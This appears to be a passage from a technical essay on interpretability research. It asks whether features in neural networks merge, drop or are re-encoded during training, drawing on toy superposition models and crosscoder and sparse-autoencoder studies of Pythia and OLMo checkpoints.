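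Merging and re-encoding can turn a feature by almost the same amount, so telling them apart requires the angle between features, which shrinks to zero when two features merge. Two neighbours in a hexagon, for example, are 60 degrees apart. If they merge halfway between their old positions, each turns by 30 degrees, and a frozen readout of unit length keeps 0.87 of the signal. For features 1 and 4 in the pentagon, which are re-encoded rather than merged, the figures are 27 degrees and 0.89.

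### What a direction means when the space can rotate

Rotating the whole hidden space leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, which is an obvious objection to describing features as turning by 9 or 27 degrees. For example, rotating a pentagon by 72 degrees moves each arrow to where its neighbour was. A readout frozen before the rotation would then attribute every signal to the wrong feature, even though no jump had occurred.

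The objection is correct for two separately trained models. The 9 and 27 degrees above depend on first choosing the best rotation. The dot products in the Gram matrix don't depend on that choice, so they are the right basis for comparing models. They also work when the hidden spaces have different numbers of dimensions, as in the twelve-month experiment, where no rotation could line up the two spaces.

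Within a single training run, directions mean more. The model's hidden space at one step is the same space as at the next, and anything outside the model that reads from it, such as a probe, stays where it is. Plain gradient descent also has no tendency to rotate the space for no reason. The loss depends on $W$ only through $W^TW$, so its gradient with respect to $W$ has the form $WS$, where $S$ is a symmetric matrix. A very small rotation changes $W$ by $AW$, where $A$ is antisymmetric ($A^T = -A$). The overlap between the two changes is

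$$\mathrm{tr}\big((WS)^T A W\big) = \mathrm{tr}\big(S\,W^T\!A W\big) = 0,$$

because $W^TAW$ is antisymmetric, and the trace of a symmetric matrix times an antisymmetric one is zero (author's calculation). To first order, no gradient step contains a pure rotation. This holds for every batch, and weight decay doesn't change it.

This protection is limited because small turns can still add up to a net rotation over a long series of shape changes. Optimisers such as Adam, which scale the step for each weight separately, can also rotate the space directly. Within a run, it is therefore safest to check both the directions, to see whether an old readout still works, and the Gram matrix, to see whether the model itself has changed.

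Comparing Gram matrices entry by entry also requires knowing which feature is which. Ivanov and colleagues point out that relabelling the features rearranges the entries of $W^TW$. This is not a problem in the toy model, because the data fix the labels.

### How much two models differ without any jump

Even with the labels fixed, a difference between two Gram matrices doesn't prove that a jump has occurred. Two runs on the same data can both end in a regular pentagon but arrange the features around it in different orders. Features 1 and 2 may be neighbours in one model and 144 degrees apart in the other.

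Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured how much the angles vary between runs. They used classifiers instead of the autoencoder from the earlier experiments. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network must compress the input into a few dimensions and predict which class has the most evidence. For each setting, they trained ten models from different random seeds, listed the cosines between all pairs of class directions in each model, and correlated the lists for all 45 pairs of models. Cosines don't depend on how the hidden space is rotated, so a correlation of 1 would mean that two models have learned the same arrangement of the same classes.

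| Inputs | 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 90 classes, 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Correlated in pairs | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Globally correlated | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

To create the global correlation, they placed the classes on a circle and made neighbouring classes likely to be active together, much like the artificial months in Prieto and colleagues' experiment. This almost fixes the order of the classes, which could be nearly arbitrary if the inputs were uncorrelated.

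If the classes were interchangeable, the average for uncorrelated inputs should be 0, because every order would be equally likely (author's calculation). The small but steady value of 0.17 suggests that something in the task or training treats some classes differently.

By the same measure, when the pentagon collapses, the correlation between the dot products before and after, taken over the six pairs of surviving features, is 0.71 if the features end up in the pairing closest to their old arrangement, and 0 or −0.71 for the other two pairings (author's calculation). In the closest case, the jump changes the overlaps less than a new random seed typically does when inputs are uncorrelated, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. A researcher who trains one model on each side of a jump and compares particular overlaps will therefore see mostly the effect of the seed. Two ways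 to avoid this are to follow one run through the jump, or to train several models on each side and compare properties that don't depend on the order of the features, such as their dimensionalities.

The differences between seeds affect behaviour. Stevinson and colleagues tested whether adversarial attacks, small changes to an input that make a model give the wrong answer, transfer from one model to another. With globally correlated inputs, 98 per cent of the attacks transferred, compared with 5 per cent with uncorrelated inputs. They also proved that two models that differ only by a rotation have the same best attack directions. So a jump that re-encodes features without dropping any can change which inputs fool the model.

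### When the list of concepts changes

A related problem arises when an artificial agent replaces its whole model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc considers an agent whose goal refers to the states or objects in its current model, which he calls its ontology. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model represents as the movement of atoms. If the agent switches from classical to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects.

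De Blanc proposes constructing a map from the states of the new model to those of the old one and evaluating the old goal through that map. He tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four locations and then learns that there are five. The best map he found matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, so the goal carries over. It assigns the new middle location to each of the two old middle locations with a probability of about one half.

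Dropping and merging resemble this situation because they change the set of concepts. Suppose a rule outside the toy model depends on the difference between features 1 and 2. Once the model has merged them, its hidden activations no longer determine that difference, so no new readout can recover it. A rule that depends on their average still works. If the model drops feature 5, any rule that depends on it loses its input.

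Re-encoding does not raise this problem, because each surviving feature in the pentagon has exactly one counterpart in the cross. A rule that refers to such a feature needs only an updated readout. De Blanc requires a good map to preserve this kind of one-to-one match between concepts, however the states are labelled. The parallel covers only the set of concepts, because the toy model has no goals and does not predict the results of actions.

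In the toy model, feature $i$ is the input coordinate $x_i$, so a change in the weights cannot change which concept it is. Even after a merger, features 1 and 2 are still separate coordinates, and researchers can check exactly what the model has lost. The toy model therefore cannot show a feature gradually coming to stand for something else, such as a direction that first responds to cats and later to all pets. Researchers have no such list of coordinates for a trained language model, so they need separate evidence that two directions found at different times encode the same concept before they can call the difference between them a re-encoding.

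## Whether concepts are re-encoded in trained language models

Researchers look for re-encoding in a language model by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during one training run. They first have to find the directions that represent the same concept at each checkpoint.

The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which learns a set of directions known as a dictionary. One could fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint and pair up similar features. *sparse features through time*, a project on the small language model Pythia-70M, reports that such matching works. But He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that it is prone to error, citing Paulo and Belrose's (2026) finding that dictionaries trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. A feature without a match at the next checkpoint may therefore be missing from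 the model or only from the dictionary.

Shi and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score is therefore weak evidence that the language model uses a particular direction.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by fitting one dictionary to all checkpoints at once. It works as follows:

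1. Run the same text through every checkpoint and record the activations $a^t(x)$ at one layer of checkpoint $t$.
2. Combine the activations from all checkpoints into a single list of feature values, $f(x) = \sigma\big(\sum_t E^t a^t(x) + b\big)$. Here $E^t$ is the encoder for checkpoint $t$, and $\sigma$ is a ReLU or a similar function.
3. Rebuild each checkpoint's activations with that checkpoint's own directions, $\hat a^t(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^t + c^t$.
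4. Adjust all of these weights to reduce the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, in the simplest version $\lambda \sum_t \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i^t\|$.

Feature $i$ has the same value on a given text at every checkpoint, and only its decoder vector $d_i^t$ can change. If the model lacks the feature at checkpoint $t$, the penalty pushes the length of $d_i^t$ towards zero. If the feature persists but its direction changes, the length stays well above zero. In an ideal crosscoder, the fifth feature's vector would shrink to zero when the pentagon collapses, and the other four would turn.

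This design defines "the same concept" as the same pattern of activity across texts, so it has no natural way to describe a concept that broadens from cats to all pets.

The shared feature values can also contain more information than any single checkpoint. If the model keeps two features apart at one checkpoint and has merged them at another, the encoder can still give them separate values because it reads both checkpoints. At the checkpoint where they are merged, their decoder vectors point the same way but are still substantially long, so length alone doesn't reveal the merger.

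A concept that persists may appear as more than one feature. The simple penalty increases by $f(\|d^1\| + \|d^2\|)$ whether one shared feature covers two checkpoints or two features cover one each (author's calculation), so only the limited size of the dictionary favours the shared feature. A re-encoded concept could therefore show up as one feature that vanishes and another that emerges. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* that such splitting wastes space in the dictionary. They observed it only rarely, among very active features.

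### Features that gain and lose influence

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) fitted crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layers of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations changed most. In Pythia-1B, accuracy on subject–verb agreement ("the keys are", not "the keys is") rose from about 50 per cent to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens.

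For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the right verb would change if they set the feature to zero. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total over the three checkpoints. Some of the results for Pythia-1B are:

| What the feature detects | Share at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man", as a word or part of one | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
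| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The "man" feature has almost no effect on the model's choice of verb at 4 billion tokens, but the effect later returns. A model can represent a feature without using it to choose a verb, so this doesn't show that the model dropped the feature and relearned it. The shares also can't show whether the feature changed direction, because they depend only on the size of its effect. Bayazit and colleagues' other measure, which compares the lengths of the decoder vectors, has the same limitation.

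Their results for OLMo-1B are consistent with re-encoding. Accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. The directions that represent existing concepts could have rotated, or the model could have learned new features unrelated to the task.

### The turn around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues did compare directions, across 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, both trained for 143,000 steps. Some features were present from random initialisation and gradually faded. The others mostly began to form around step 1,000, and most of these lasted for more than 60 per cent of the checkpoints. They also trained linear probes for the features at each checkpoint, to check that the length of a decoder vector indicates whether the feature is present. Probe error was lower when the vector was longer, with an average correlation of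 −0.87.

In Pythia-160M, the directions of emergent features before about step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal to their directions afterward. The directions then changed more slowly, and the final ones kept "notable cosine similarities" to those just after step 1,000. Two random directions in the model's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04 in magnitude (author's calculation), so even a moderate similarity is a sign of continuity.

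The sharp turn is probably not re-encoding, because most of these features were only beginning to form around step 1,000. The crosscoder keeps a short vector even for a feature the model doesn't have yet, and that vector still has a direction. The comparison across step 1,000 is therefore mostly between the direction of a real feature and that of a placeholder. Of the three possible outcomes of a jump, this fits a gained feature best.

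The slower turning is better evidence of re-encoding because the features exist at both checkpoints being compared. This turning could still consist of jumps. Ge and colleagues averaged over features for every pair of checkpoints, which would hide jumps that happen at different times, as in the wide toy models.

The same table of checkpoint pairs, made separately for each feature, could distinguish gradual random drift from a single jump. If a feature's direction turns a little at random between checkpoints, the cosines multiply, so a cosine of 0.97 between neighbouring checkpoints falls to 0.54 over 20 intervals (author's calculation). If the direction jumps once, the checkpoints form two blocks, with cosines near 1 within each block and much lower between them.

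Ge and colleagues also calculated each feature's dimensionality, $D_i$, from the decoder vectors. The total fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70 per cent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. The average over the 98,304 dictionary features is therefore about 0.005, and at most 1,536 of them could have the digon's value of 1/2 (author's calculations). The total can't show whether individual features cluster at fixed fractions, as they did in the toy model.

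Ge and colleagues found that a model can also change how it performs a task by relying on different features. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the main contribution alternated between features that mark the phrase separating subject and verb. This can happen without any of those features changing direction.

### Drift after a feature's meaning has settled

In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's dictionary, so each feature keeps its number from one checkpoint to the next. Their main results are for layer 4 of Pythia-410M.

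They counted a feature as formed once the texts that activated it most strongly had a stable meaning. After that point, its direction often kept drifting and settled only late in training. This is the most direct report of re-encoding among the studies described here, since the concept stays the same while its direction moves. Much of the turning happened early, as the cosine similarity between a feature's current and final directions rose quickly while the feature was forming and then levelled off at high values. Most features formed gradually, judging by how closely the activations for their strongest examples clustered together.

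The same study found features that kept the same index but changed meaning, for example from one word to another or from a single word to a broader concept. The model may have changed what a direction represents, or a new round of dictionary training may have moved one of the dictionary's directions from one model feature to a neighbouring one.

Xu and colleagues report a control indicating that the convergence of features is not merely an artefact of their method. One could measure how much drift the dictionary adds by running the same chain of training on copies of a single checkpoint, since any drift would then come from the dictionary alone.

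### Directions whose labels are known

The rows of a language model's unembedding matrix are labeled by token. Each token in the vocabulary has one row, and the model scores the token by taking the dot product of that row with the final hidden state. The same row corresponds to "dog" at every checkpoint, just as column $W_i$ corresponds to feature $i$ in the toy model.

He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to these rows instead of activations, so each feature is a direction shared by a group of tokens. They used 32 checkpoints from each of Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B. To find when the rows changed most, they combined six measures into a score. Two of the measures are how far decoder vectors turn between neighbouring checkpoints and how much their similarity to the final direction changes.

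In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and 1,621, about 1 per cent of the way through training. He et al. compared it with scores calculated after shifting the six measures in time independently of one another. Peaks this high would be unlikely by chance ($p = 0.005$ for the two smaller models and $p = 0.04$ for Pythia-6.9B). In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but the peak was not clearly higher than expected by chance ($p = 0.12$).

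Some of this change affected features that already existed, since He and colleagues' rules classify 98 per cent of the features in Pythia-6.9B as persistent. But the score mixes turning with other changes, so it doesn't measure how far directions turned. It also can't show how abrupt the change was, because every window they considered covers about a threefold range of steps, and the selected one contains only two checkpoints, steps 512 and 1,000.

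The rows also gained new structure at about the same time. In Pythia-160M, linear probes on the rows initially identified word categories, such as animals, at chance accuracy (50 per cent). All 35 categories were recognisable by step 1,000, and the probes' median accuracy reached 87 per cent by the end of training.

He and colleagues also tested frozen readouts by decoding the hidden states of one checkpoint with the unembedding matrix of another. Pythia-1B at step 1,000 chose the right verb on 80 per cent of test items with its own matrix. The final matrix, from 142,000 steps later, raised this to 92.5 per cent. When they first rotated the final matrix to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 57 per cent.

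This result may mean that the direction separating singular from plural was already near its final position at step 1,000, and that the rotation moved the readout away from it. If so, this concept needed little re-encoding after that step. After the early reorganisation, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with the matrix from the same checkpoint or a neighbouring one. This is consistent with a slow drift that makes an old readout work gradually less well.

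A sudden rise in a model's accuracy is poor evidence of a sudden change in its features. By step 512, a linear probe could distinguish singular from plural subjects almost perfectly in Pythia-6.9B, while the model's own outputs were still at chance. The concept was already present, but the readout did not yet use it. In models with 31 million parameters, raising only the readout's learning rate made its features peak earlier, with little effect on the final loss.

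### How much the method contributes

The choice of dictionary can greatly change how many features seem to persist. He and colleagues fitted several dictionaries of 8,192 features to the same Pythia-160M checkpoints and varied how strongly training penalised non-sparse solutions:

| Weight of the sparsity penalty | Early features that fade | Persistent features | Late features |
|---|---|---|---|
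| 0.4 | 43% | 1% | 55% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

The share of features that fade early also depends on which checkpoints the dictionary includes. In Pythia-1B, it was 24 per cent when the dictionary included the first checkpoints, but only 0.02 per cent when it started at step 256. The timing of the reorganisation is much more robust, as 20 of the 21 Pythia dictionaries gave the same window. The share of each kind of feature also differed by no more than about one percentage point between dictionaries that differed only in their random seed, though these dictionaries may not have contained the same individual features.

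Some of the measured changes in direction may not affect the model's outputs. Just before the unembedding, the model multiplies each coordinate of the hidden state by a learned gain. Doubling one gain and halving the corresponding column of the unembedding matrix changes the angles between the matrix's rows but leaves every output the same. He and colleagues remove differences in overall scale between checkpoints, but they don't correct for this rescaling of individual coordinates.

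The direction that represents a concept also changes from layer to layer within a trained model. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) measured this for 17 concepts in 29 models. It defined a concept's direction as the average activation for sentences that express the concept minus the average for matched sentences that don't. A concept's directions in the first and last layers where it took shape had an average cosine of 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation noise alone would have left the cosine at about 0.97.

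Removing a concept's direction reduced the separation between the two groups of sentences by 66 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for a random direction.

No weights change in Henry's experiment, so the rotation across layers is not re-encoding over the course of training. It could look like re-encoding, however, if only one layer is measured. If a concept started to form one layer earlier as training continued, measurements at layer 6 would capture a later stage of the same rotation and show a new direction. Measuring several layers at each checkpoint would reveal the shift.

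### Do old probes survive fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on new data, for example to turn it into a chat assistant. A frozen readout can therefore be tested on the same model before and after fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues cite two 2024 works on whether sparse autoencoders transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned version. Kissane, Conmy and colleagues give their answer in their title, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea ask the question in their title.

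Successful transfer would suggest that most directions have moved little. But a dictionary contains thousands of readouts, so average performance can be good even if a few of them fail the way the frozen readout for the pentagon's dropped feature did.

A stricter test would compare old and newly fitted probes separately for each concept, using labelled examples. The checkpoint studies in this section all examine pre-training, so they don't establish how often fine-tuning re-encodes or drops a concept.

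### What would show a jump

These studies provide evidence of drift, in which feature directions turn gradually while concepts persist, but none has shown a language model jumping from one discrete arrangement of features to another. The fastest changes occur early in training, when the model is also gaining many new features. The public Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to show how quickly these changes happen. There are none between steps 512 and 1,000 and only one every 1,000 steps after that, so a change that took 4 steps could look the same as one that took 400.

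Xu and colleagues prove that activations can change only slightly in a single training step if the gradients are bounded and the learning rate is small enough. This doesn't rule out jumps, since the toy model's dynamical transitions also consist of many small steps between longer plateaus.

A convincing measurement would follow the interference between known concepts through a single training run. At each checkpoint $t$, let $d_j^t$ be the direction in which the activations move when concept $j$ is present, and let $r_i^t$ be a newly fitted linear readout for concept $i$. The number

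$$G_{ij}^t = r_i^t \cdot d_j^t$$

is the signal that concept $j$ produces in the readout of concept $i$. If an invertible matrix $A$ rotates or stretches the hidden space, the directions become $A d_j^t$, the readouts become $A^{-T} r_i^t$, and every $G_{ij}^t$ stays the same (author's calculation). With the toy model's own readout, this table is the Gram matrix.

In a jump, several of these numbers would change together over a short period between long plateaus, whereas drift would produce small changes throughout the run. The change would count as re-encoding only if the concept also remained readable throughout, which could be checked by fitting a new nonlinear readout.

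Labelled sentences like Henry's could define the concepts, so the result wouldn't depend on a dictionary's random seed. Estimating each direction twice from separate sentences would show how much of the change is noise.

A researcher could then restart training several times from just before the change, with the text in a different order each time. If two arrangements compete, as the pentagon and the two digons do, some runs should end in one and some in the other, with few in between.

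The names of the months would be a good first test. In Prieto and colleagues' toy models, their arrangement depended on the number of dimensions. When the months form a circle, their overlaps are large, so a change of shape should be easy to detect.
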